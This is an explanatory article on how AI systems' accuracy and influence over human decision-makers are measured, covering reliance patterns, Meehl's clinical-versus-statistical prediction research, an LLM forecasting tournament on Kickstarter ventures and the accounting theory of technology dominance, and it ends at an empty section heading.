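# Technological dominance of an AI system over human decision-makers: what it means and how it is measured

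## Human alone, AI alone and human with AI: the comparison and its terms

Technological dominance is a computer system's strong influence over the decisions of the people it advises. The idea dates from accounting research in the 1990s and now applies to AI systems that read X-rays, answer factual questions or recommend how much stock to order. The word "dominance" can mean two different things, that such a system is more accurate than its users or that it changes their minds.

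The difference matters because people usually make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. How much of a system's accuracy carries over to the final decision therefore depends on which advice its users accept.

### The advisory set-up

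Suppose a radiologist has to say whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The radiologist looks at the image and records an initial judgement. Software then displays its own answer, and the radiologist, who is free to ignore it, records a final decision. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), its main advantage is that the initial judgement lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from what the person would have decided anyway.

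Because one case is too little to judge an adviser by, researchers score people and systems over a decision set, a collection of cases that each have a ground truth, the answer that counts as right. The ground truth is sometimes a plain fact, such as whether the person in a photograph is over 21, but in medicine it is often an expert opinion. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the work of 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. Martin counted a finding as present if five expert radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%, so a radiologist who disagreed with the panel was wrong by definition.

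The comparison uses three scores, each measured against the ground truth. The human's initial judgements give the score of the human alone, the AI's advice gives the score of the AI alone, and the human's final decisions give the score of the human with AI.

All three scores have to come from the same cases, because cases differ enormously in difficulty. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions from nine sources to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On Hidden Agenda, where the task is to detect deception, the majority vote of the human participants was right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the human majority was right 12.5% of the time. Comparing that score with the model's score on Hidden Agenda would put the AI 69 points ahead,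 even though the human majority did better than the model on Hidden Agenda. A claim that one is more accurate than the other therefore applies only to the cases tested, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accordingly define team performance relative to one task and one dataset.

Studies can hold the cases constant in several ways. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on ordering stock, fixed customer demand and deliveries in advance, so that people, AI and teams all faced identical conditions. In medical imaging, health authorities often expect "fully crossed" studies, in which every reader reads every case, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, an overview of US regulation. However, showing someone the same case twice can make the AI's effect harder to isolate. Some of the radiologists in Martin's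 data got the AI's help only on a second review of the same 50 cases, so any improvement mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of a second look. The judge-advisor arrangement has the same weakness, since the person making the final decision is also reconsidering the case.

### Accuracy and influence

An AI system has dominance in accuracy over a decision set when, working alone, it scores higher than both the human alone and the human with AI. The second comparison is needed because, if people with the system's advice outscored the system, accuracy would give no reason to leave them out of the decision.

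Dominance in influence is the degree to which the advice changes people's decisions, for better or worse. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) use the word in this sense in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. They divide the influence into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, which they call algorithm appreciation. Automation bias here means giving up a right judgement to follow wrong advice.

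Either kind of dominance can occur without the other. Accurate advice may have little effect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Participants similarly put weight on their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

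Conversely, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and task monitoring that people act on incorrect advice from automated systems, and evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested an extreme case, using questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that its AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, participants without access to the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, while those who could consult it answered 10% correctly. Average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Paying ten cents for each right answer and charging ten cents for each wrong one raised accuracy to 33% without the AI and 17% with it, leaving most of the gap in place. Because the questions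 were chosen for the AI's errors, these figures don't indicate how often real advice is bad, but they do show that an AI can strongly influence people even when its advice is almost always wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People scored about 46% unaided, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw told PsyPost that participants who opened the chat followed right advice more than 90% of the time and still followed wrong advice about 80% of the time.

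A system's influence also varies between its users. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Across the group, the rejection rate fell from 30% at the start to 12% by the second year. An acceptance rate alone, however, does not show whether the radiologists were right to accept the flags.

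### Eight reliance patterns in a hundred cases

To find out whether advice helped, researchers need to know whether the person's initial judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision were each right. For a yes-or-no question there are eight possible combinations, which they write as three-digit codes in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The code 011, for instance, means that the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person then decided correctly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these codes reliance patterns. The table applies them to an invented set of 100 cases.

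| Pattern | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Person and AI are both right, and the person keeps the answer | 60 |
| 000 | Person and AI are both wrong, and the person keeps the answer | 10 |
| 101 | The person keeps a right judgement against wrong advice | 7 |
| 100 | The person gives up a right judgement for wrong advice (automation bias) | 3 |
| 011 | The person gives up a wrong judgement for right advice | 8 |
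| 010 | The person keeps a wrong judgement against right advice (self-anchoring) | 12 |
| 001 | Both are wrong, and the person switches to the right answer | 0 |
| 110 | Both are right, and the person switches to the wrong answer | 0 |

The person's initial judgement was right in 60 + 7 + 3 = 70 cases, the AI in 60 + 8 + 12 = 80, and the final decision in 60 + 7 + 8 = 75. The person with the AI was therefore right in 5 more cases than the person alone and 5 fewer than the AI alone.

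Both effects come from the 30 cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. The person switched to the AI's answer in 11 of them, which gained 8 right answers and lost 3, a net gain of 5 over the human alone. In the other 19, the person kept their own answer and was right 7 times and wrong 12 times, a net loss of 5 against the AI alone. Choosing the right answer in every disagreement would have given a score of 90, because the person and the AI were both wrong in only 10 cases.

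Real data can look much like this. In a study of heartbeat recordings that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi reanalysed, medical professionals scored 59% alone, a simulated AI scored 70%, and the professionals with its advice scored 66%. Real data can also leave room to improve on the better of the two. Across eight of the nine sources that Xu and colleagues used, the human majority was right on 49.9% of questions and the model on 68.9%, while at least one of them was right on 77.8%. Reaching 77.8% would require knowing which to believe whenever only one was right. When Xu and colleagues chose between the human and AI answers by confidence, they reached 69.3%.

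The two zeros in the table are a simplification. In patterns 001 and 110, the person and the AI agree, and the person then decides the opposite. Campagner and colleagues counted this odd behaviour in 1 of 840 decisions in the heartbeat study and in 26 of 288 in a study of spinal X-rays.

Much of this cannot be seen without the first digit of the code. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under What Influence*, define influence by whether the system's output changes the user's mind, and point out that several common measures compare only the advice with the final decision, which captures agreement. In the hundred cases, the final decision matches the advice 81 times, which suggests a very influential system, but in 70 of those cases the person had agreed with the AI before seeing its answer, and the advice changed the other 11 decisions.

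Casolin and colleagues criticise the older practice of labelling every acceptance of wrong advice "over-reliance", which has the same problem. Under that practice, 13 cases here would count as over-reliance, although in 10 of them the person had already made the mistake unaided. Formulas built on the eight patterns are meant to improve on this.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy, which many authors call complementarity, means that the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In the hundred cases, the human with AI scored 75, which is augmentation because the human alone scored 70, but not synergy because the AI alone scored 80. To reach synergy, the person would have had to decide correctly in six of the 15 disagreements that ended in the wrong decision.

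The two tests can give different results only when the AI alone is right more often than the human alone, which is called algorithmic advantage. When the human alone is better than the AI alone, a human with AI passes both tests by outperforming the human alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But it is weak evidence that the person contributes anything. Someone who copied every answer from the AI in the example would score 80, ten more than the human alone, and would pass the test of augmentation without exercising any judgement.

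Most experiments with generative AI nevertheless do not report how the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis*, an automated review of this research (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), collected 1,955 effect sizes, each a standardised difference between people working with AI and people working without it. Only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. For the other 1,784, the data do not show whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone would have done.

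The stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* did include that score, and it found synergy. Averaged over three scenarios, the teams scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the AI working separately, each with recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm.

People who look at numbers like 70, 80 and 75 draw different conclusions about what to do. Some, following a view that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, would let the more accurate system decide and accept its score of 80. Others, in the tradition of the theory of technology dominance that Arnold and Sutton (1998) proposed, would measure how the advice affects human judgement, including the three right answers that the person gave up. Still others would try to design teams that outperform both the person and the AI, with a score closer to 90.

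## Dominance as higher accuracy: the case for letting the system decide

The argument for letting the more accurate system decide began with formulas that a clerk could work out by hand. Meehl set it out in 1954 in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person, such as test scores or a criminal record, to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgement. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table produces the forecast, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same result.

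### Formulas against clinicians

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of human and mechanical prediction back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each offender, including the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. According to Meehl's figures, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the count was right in 76% of its predictions of successful parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two of the psychiatrists. It was right in 69% of its predictions of failure, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown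 number of doubtful cases, whereas the count covered everyone.

In other studies, the experts had much more information than the formula. In 1943, Sarbin compared counsellors at the University of Minnesota with an equation that predicted first-year grades from a student's high school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both numbers, along with personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, it was 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation.

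Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the one exception rested on inflated statistics and was actually a tie. In 1954, Meehl thought it too early for a general law, because nearly all the studies involved predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and few included much information about how skilled the clinicians were.

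Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' and other experts' predictions with those of a formula, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. They excluded studies that tested the two methods on different people, or that let clinicians skip hard cases while the formula had to answer them all. They counted a study as favouring one method only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the clinician did better in 8. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference, and the 8 exceptions did not cluster in any field or profession where one might advise people to trust the expert. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found the formula about 10% more accurate on average,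 and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

The formula seldom lost, but about half the time it didn't clearly win either. Grove and Meehl would use the formula in ties because it is usually cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But automation sometimes costs more. In 1996, a commercial service that interpreted a well-known personality test charged about $30 a case, when a clinician earning $30 an hour could do the job in 10 to 40 minutes. In a tie, the argument for automation therefore depends on local prices rather than accuracy.

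In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this record that, in problems of social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts who have the same evidence, and typically more reliable. They call this the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling.

### Why a fixed rule does better

Part of the explanation is that experts are better at noticing things than at combining them. In one study Meehl described, skilled judges read records of client interviews and rated several specific features of each case. A crude formula that combined these ratings correlated at 0.52 with later progress in a fresh sample of 47 clients. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

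A formula can use subjective judgments as well as hard numbers. In 1941 Wittman devised a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were highly subjective, such as whether a psychiatrist judged the patient's character to be more "anal" or more "oral", yet the scale predicted far better than the psychiatric staff did. Meehl's argument is about how to combine evidence, and people can still supply much of that evidence.

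A formula also weighs the same facts the same way every time. That consistency may matter more than finding the ideal weights. Grove and Meehl cite research in which equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well, though in their own count, formulas with statistically fitted weights did best.

Melton tested a compromise in which the expert sees the formula's prediction and may overrule it. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* also reproduces this study. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction still tended to do worse than the equation, a result of borderline significance. But poor predictors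 caught up with the good ones when they could use the statistical table. In present-day terms, the advice produced augmentation without synergy, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the equation alone.

Clinicians have to choose between clinical and statistical prediction when the two conflict, though many replied that they used both methods and had no need to choose. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, lists the argument that they must choose among his main contributions. Grove and Meehl give the example of an applicant to dental school. If the equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the same person. It has to follow one forecast, and it makes sense to prefer whichever method has been right more often.

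Clinicians also objected that statistics describe groups, whereas they deal with individuals. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between two revolvers. One has five of its six chambers loaded and the other has one. The choice matters even though the prisoner will play only once. They do concede that choosing the group is a real difficulty, because every patient belongs to many groups and the estimated probability depends on which one is used.

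Grove and Meehl ask experts who believe they personally predict better than the formula to show their track record. Suppose that 20 studies test five clinicians each, and that one or two of the hundred beat the formula. A clinician who has never counted their correct and incorrect predictions has little reason to claim to be one of them.

### Four strengths of dominance

Meehl's evidence is mostly about averages, and an average doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Dominance over a decision set can mean at least four things, some much harder to achieve than others. To see the differences, suppose that 40 of the hundred patients in the previous section are ill and 60 are healthy. A miss is an ill patient judged healthy, and a false alarm is a healthy patient judged ill. The bottom row of the table shows one way the 75 correct final decisions could be split between ill and healthy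 patients.

| | Ill patients right (of 40) | Healthy patients right (of 60) | Misses | False alarms | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| AI alone | 28 | 52 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Human with AI | 31 | 44 | 9 | 16 | 75 |

The weakest kind of dominance is higher average accuracy, or algorithmic advantage. If X is the truth, A the AI's answer and H the human's initial judgement, it requires that Pr(A = X) > Pr(H = X). The AI meets this condition because it is right 80% of the time and the human's initial judgement is right 70% of the time.

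Campagner and colleagues give the name Meehl's postulate to a stricter condition, under which the AI must be better both at detecting the illness and at ruling it out:

Pr(X = ill and A = ill) > Pr(X = ill and H = ill)

Pr(X = healthy and A = healthy) > Pr(X = healthy and H = healthy)

Here the AI fails because it identifies only 28 of the ill patients to the human's 30, although it clears 52 healthy patients to the human's 40. Wittman's electroshock scale, by contrast, met a five-way version of the postulate. It had a higher hit rate than the psychiatrists in each of five outcome groups, from remission to no improvement. Among patients who went into remission, it was right 90% of the time, against 52% for the psychiatrists. Its hit rate was weakest among the slightly improved, at 46% against 34%.

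A hospital may care less about the number of mistakes than about the harm they do. Let r be the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the total harm from a set of decisions is r × misses + false alarms, which gives 12r + 8 for the AI and 10r + 20 for the human. These are equal when r is 6, so the AI does less harm below that value and the human does less above it. If r is 10, the total is 128 for the AI and 120 for the human, even though the AI makes ten fewer mistakes. Ordinary accuracy sets r to 1, which few doctors would do for a serious disease.

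An AI whose answers are fixed has a lower expected cost than the human at every value of r only if it has no more misses and no more false alarms, and fewer of at least one. Any AI that satisfies Meehl's postulate meets this condition. But many systems report a probability, which lets the hospital move the cut-off as the costs change. To minimise expected cost, it should treat a patient as ill when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + r), which is 50% when r is 1 and about 14% when r is 6. An AI with fewer misses and fewer false alarms than doctors at a cut-off of 50% might be poor at telling a 5% risk from a 20% risk, and doctors told to be more cautious might then do better at a higher r. For these systems, lower expected cost at every value of r is a stronger claim than Meehl's postulate at a single cut-off, and a study that reports only one cut-off cannot establish it.

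The strongest claim is that the AI is at least as good as the human on every case, so the human is never right where the AI is wrong. One counterexample refutes this, and the hundred cases contain ten. The claim also fails in the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, where the clinician's initial judgement was right and the AI wrong in 9% to 17% of decisions.

All four conditions compare the AI with the human alone, so the AI must be compared separately with the human with AI. In the example, the human with AI has a total loss of 9r + 16, which is lower than the AI's 12r + 8 when r, the loss from a miss relative to a false alarm, exceeds 2⅔. If r is 3, the totals are 50 for the human alone, 44 for the AI alone and 43 for the human with AI. A hospital that weighs errors this way would do better with the AI than with an unaided doctor, and slightly better still with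 a doctor using the AI. Meehl's postulate does not settle whether the AI should decide alone, since Campagner and colleagues point out that, when an illness is common, calling a patient ill whenever either the human or the AI does so may beat the AI alone.

### Broken legs

The best-known objection to letting the formula decide comes from Meehl's own book. Suppose an equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor knows that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation. Experts sometimes have similar knowledge about a patient or an applicant, so it seems perverse to stop them from acting on it.

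Meehl replied that people see too many broken legs. A broken leg is easy to verify and settles the question. Experts usually make exceptions for reasons that are less certain and less decisive, such as an impression from an interview or an odd detail in a case history. An expert who is free to overrule the formula will therefore catch some real exceptions and imagine others. On a yes-or-no question, each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken one removes one, so overriding improves accuracy only if it is right more than half the time. In the hundred cases, the person rejected the AI's answer 19 times and was right in 7 of them.

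The older studies give this reply some support. In most of the 136 that Grove and Meehl counted, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and no study gave the formula the extra information. If broken legs were common and experts were good at spotting them, the clinicians should have done well in these studies, but they clearly did better than the formula in only 8. However, forecasting from scratch is a different task from looking at a formula's answer and deciding whether to make an exception.

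The clinical studies in Campagner and colleagues come closer, because the clinicians saw the AI's answer before making their final decision. In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and clinicians who disagreed with it and kept their own answer were wrong more often than right. They were wrong 238 times and right 202 times for knee scans, 102 to 71 for heartbeat recordings, 649 to 410 for the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding, and 350 to 336 for lesions of the small bowel. In the other three studies, the unaided clinicians were slightly or clearly more accurate than the AI, and those who kept their own answer were mostly right. In the largest of these three, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

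Meehl's reply fits the cases where the machine is ahead, though in the small-bowel study it was only barely ahead. The reply does not describe a fixed weakness in people. Whether the AI was real may also matter. It was simulated in all four studies where the overrides went badly, and real in two of the three where they went well. Specialists may find a real system's mistakes easier to recognise than a simulated one's.

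Campagner and colleagues' formal version of the broken-leg condition also counts any case in which the human is right and the algorithm wrong, including lucky guesses. Genuine broken legs, where the person knew something that showed the prediction to be wrong, are presumably less common. Grove and Meehl suggest adding the relevant fact to the formula when the same kind of exception keeps turning up. This doesn't cover rare events that nobody thought to include, for which there may never be enough data to fit a weight.

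### A tournament on technology ventures

Each of Meehl's formulas made one kind of prediction, but general-purpose language models can attempt forecasts for which nobody has built a formula, including some that managers think depend on experience. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared such models with people at predicting which technology ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website.

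The researchers took 30 American projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money, so neither the models nor the people could know the results. They gathered all the predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and deposited them in a public archive before the outcomes were known. Every forecaster worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, team and risks but left out the money raised so far. Every project produced a result regardless of how the forecasters had ranked it, unlike in parole decisions, where only people who are released have the chance to reoffend.

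The models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, along with several that anyone can download, all since superseded. Each model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects once in each order, and the number of wins determined its ranking of the projects. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who each made three comparisons, and pooled the results into one ranking. Three investors, all students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

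The table compares the rankings with the money the projects eventually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 is what guessing would produce.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

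The best model's lead over the pooled managers is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), which is unsurprising with 30 projects. Publicity for the study made that second lead look larger than it was. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* both report that the best human got about 60% of pairs right, as does the paper's introduction, but the paper's detailed results give 67%.

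The choice of measure matters here, as it does in the hundred cases. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926, so an investor would mostly want to find the few big successes. Csaszar and colleagues therefore calculated the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks as a share of what the true top five raised. The pooled managers, whose overall ranking was hardly better than chance, reached 85%, about the same as the leading models. The best investor reached 50%. The managers' mistakes were mainly in ranking mediocre projects against each other, which would have cost an investor little.

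The researchers then combined forecasts. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, higher than the investor's but lower than Gemini's alone. Larger groups of humans, models or both also did worse than Gemini. Only Gemini paired with GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, but the gain was too small to be significant. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding a human filter to a much more accurate system reintroduces errors the system had avoided.

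This does not show that people with AI advice would do worse than the AI. No investor had the chance to reconsider after seeing a model's forecast. The hybrid forecasts were calculated after both the investors and the models had finished, and Csaszar and colleagues say that their results do not rule out gains from working together. Averaging also lets the weaker forecaster influence every comparison, whereas a person taking advice can accept it in most cases and reject it in a few.

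Using "the best model" as the standard is also a problem because nobody knew which model that was until the money had come in. A firm choosing in October 2025 might reasonably have picked Claude, which did well on common benchmarks but finished near the bottom of the models here. The researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human forecasters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 versions were again among the strongest. The models' rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of about 0.54, so past performance was a useful but far from perfect guide to which model to trust. Meehl had the same worry about "the best clinician", who might just be the luckiest of several mediocre guessers.

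The identical summaries made the contest fair, but they also removed most opportunities for people to notice a decisive fact the system lacked. An investor who had met the founders, or who knew that a competitor was about to launch something similar, would normally have used that knowledge. Csaszar and colleagues therefore apply their findings most directly to early screening, where evaluators rank many proposals on standard information and the market decides the outcome. They are more doubtful about acquisitions, where success depends partly on how well the buyer runs the company afterwards.

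## Dominance as influence: the theory of technology dominance

In the 1980s, large accounting firms expected expert systems, programs that give advice based on stored specialist knowledge, to cut labour costs and spread scarce expertise. About a decade later, the firms had almost entirely abandoned the effort. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) says that Arnold and Sutton's 1998 theory was partly an attempt to explain why. The theory also predicted what happens to professionals who do use such systems.

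Meehl had asked whether the person or the formula was more accurate, but Arnold and Sutton were more interested in how the system affects the person's judgement. In their theory, reliance means taking the system's workings and output into account when making a decision, and it comes in degrees. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an online reference page, defines dominance as the state in which the decision aid, not its user, takes primary control of the decision. A system cannot dominate people who ignore it, so the theory starts with reliance.

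### When people rely on an aid

The first four of the theory's eight propositions each concern one factor:

1. **Task experience.** Among people with low to moderate experience of a task, those with more experience rely on the aid less.
2. **Task complexity.** People rely on the aid more when the task strains their abilities.
3. **Familiarity.** Experienced people facing a complex task rely more on an aid they know from use or training.
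4. **Cognitive fit.** They also rely more on an aid that works through the problem in the way they would.

A trainee who does not know how to judge whether a company will go bankrupt has little choice but to use the aid, while a senior partner can manage without it. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) explains that experienced users find an aid worth the effort only when the other three factors favour it.

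The authors later replaced "cognitive fit" with "cognitive congruence". Fit assumed that the user knew the best way to solve the problem, but most studies had tested experienced people who were not really experts. Congruence requires only that the aid seems to reason as an expert would. The revised model is

reliance = ƒ(task expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)

The function has no specified form or weights, so the theory predicts the direction of each effect but not its size.

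Hampton (2005) ran the only experiment designed to test all four propositions together. According to Sutton and colleagues, it strongly supported the predictions about experience, complexity and fit. It could not test familiarity because every participant claimed to be highly familiar with the aid. Williams (2020) found support for all four factors in more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments, but used a rough measure of complexity. It counted the cues the algorithm used, which describes the aid better than the task.

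An experiment on detecting deception gave the theory weaker support. Jensen and colleagues (2010) gave novices and professionals a decision aid in a law-enforcement scenario. Both groups became more accurate, and the novices relied on the aid much more than the professionals did, as the theory predicts. But both groups tended to ignore the aid when its assessment contradicted theirs, and in those cases the professionals often didn't look at the aid's explanation.

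Two of these findings are hard to reconcile with the theory. Under the theory, novices should defer to the aid because they have no better option, but they too resisted it. Many professionals also passed up the chance to learn how the aid reasons, although experienced users should care about this because familiarity and fit persuade them to rely on it. An aid can correct a mistake only by disagreeing with the user, so both groups lost some of the help it could have given.

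### Mismatched expertise

The fifth and sixth propositions concern decision quality. When the user and the aid differ in expertise, the theory predicts that less expert users run a greater risk of making poor decisions. When their expertise matches, relying more on the aid should lead to better decisions.

Many systems need the user to gather and interpret the facts. According to the theory, a novice may enter the wrong ones and can't tell whether the resulting advice is reasonable. An expert can do both, and can treat the system as what Arnold and Sutton call an "electronic colleague", considering its advice and sometimes rejecting it.

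The theory's warning applies to systems that take judgement to use. Meehl's clerk is not a counterexample, because the parole formula left so little to interpret that a clerk who knew nothing about criminology could apply it as well as anyone. The risk is also relative, since a novice with an aid may make worse decisions than an expert with the same aid and still do better than a novice working alone.

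Experiments with tax software broadly support the distinction between novices and experts. Masselli and colleagues (2002) and Noga and Arnold (2002) found that some of the software's prompts led novices to make worse decisions, while experienced users considered the prompts without overreacting. In the Masselli experiment, the prompts lowered taxpayers' confidence and they overpaid their taxes. Arnold and colleagues (2004) found a similar difference in insolvency work. Their system made novices overreact and increased the bias in their decisions, while partners, directors and managers used its advice to reduce biases they already had.

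Goddard and colleagues (2014) counted how often physicians gave up a diagnosis that the system had not listed. In 5.2% of all cases, they gave up a correct diagnosis. More experienced physicians were less prone to this. The figure is a rate of automation bias, pattern 100 in the earlier table. Whether the physicians were better or worse off with the system also depends on how many wrong diagnoses it led them to correct.

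The aid's design matters as well as the user's expertise. Seow (2011) asked people to assess a company's internal controls, the checks that guard against error and fraud. One system made users work through a fixed list of controls, while the other showed a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the fixed list were more likely to miss weaknesses that the system did not list.

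### Losing skill

According to the seventh proposition, auditors who keep using an aid lose skill in the work it covers. Experienced auditors may forget what they no longer practise, and newcomers may never learn what their predecessors learned by doing the work themselves.

McCall and colleagues (2008) tested the effect on learners. One group of management accountants studied with a computer system that made information easy to find, and another searched printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the course. Several weeks later, when neither group could consult anything, the computer group remembered less and performed worse, which the project results alone would not have shown.

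Dowling and colleagues (2008) looked at a longer period. They took data from an experiment in which senior auditors from several firms had identified audit risks by hand, and compared the results by the type of software each firm used. Auditors from firms with highly restrictive software, which dictates the order and content of the work, did significantly worse. This fits the theory, but the auditors were not randomly assigned to firms, and firms that choose restrictive software may also recruit or train people differently.

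The eighth proposition applies the same concern to whole professions. Knowledge in a field grows when experts with different ideas argue, so the theory predicts that a field will stop advancing if everyone learns from the same system. Sutton and colleagues concede that this is even harder to test, since it's unclear how anyone would recognise a stagnant field. They also allow that systems might instead help a field advance, because designing new ones can produce knowledge and AI is already used to look for new relationships in medical research findings. The original argument makes most sense for systems that only pass on what experts already know.

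### What the extension adds

The eight propositions predict that novices will make worse decisions and that users will lose skill, but give little detail about how this happens. The 2022 paper was a draft of *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2023), which keeps the theory's three phases and tries to explain what causes them.

For novices, the draft borrows the idea of transactive memory from research on groups, in which colleagues can share the burden of remembering if each knows some things and knows whom to ask about the rest. A novice with an intelligent system contributes nothing and remembers only where to look. The novice also spends more effort on operating the system than on the decision, and comes to mistake the system's knowledge for their own. In a 2014 case study by Dowling and Leech, junior auditors thought they were better than their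 predecessors because the software made the work easy, but their senior colleagues doubted that the juniors could manage without it.

Experts face a different danger, which is losing their expertise. The extension predicts that they will make better decisions with systems that keep them involved and show how they use information. Some designers would instead let experts hand over a task whenever they trust the system, but the extension predicts that experts would then hand over more and more, lose practice and drift back towards the level of a novice. The theory therefore describes a feedback loop in which reliance reduces expertise and this loss leads to more reliance.

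Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from pilots and other operators monitoring automated equipment, or from people using internet search engines. Sutton and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether the same effects occur with systems that advise professionals. Evidence on their remedy, greater transparency, is mixed. In a 2006 follow-up to the insolvency experiment, experts relied more on a system that provided explanations, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. The professionals in the deception experiment often ignored the explanations.

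In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic used the extended theory to guide interviews with 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms. The interviewees said their firms limited AI to narrow tasks, generally left its use optional and trained junior staff to counter the loss of skill. The interviews describe what firms intend but don't show whether junior auditors can do the work unaided.

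### Seven years of automated accounting

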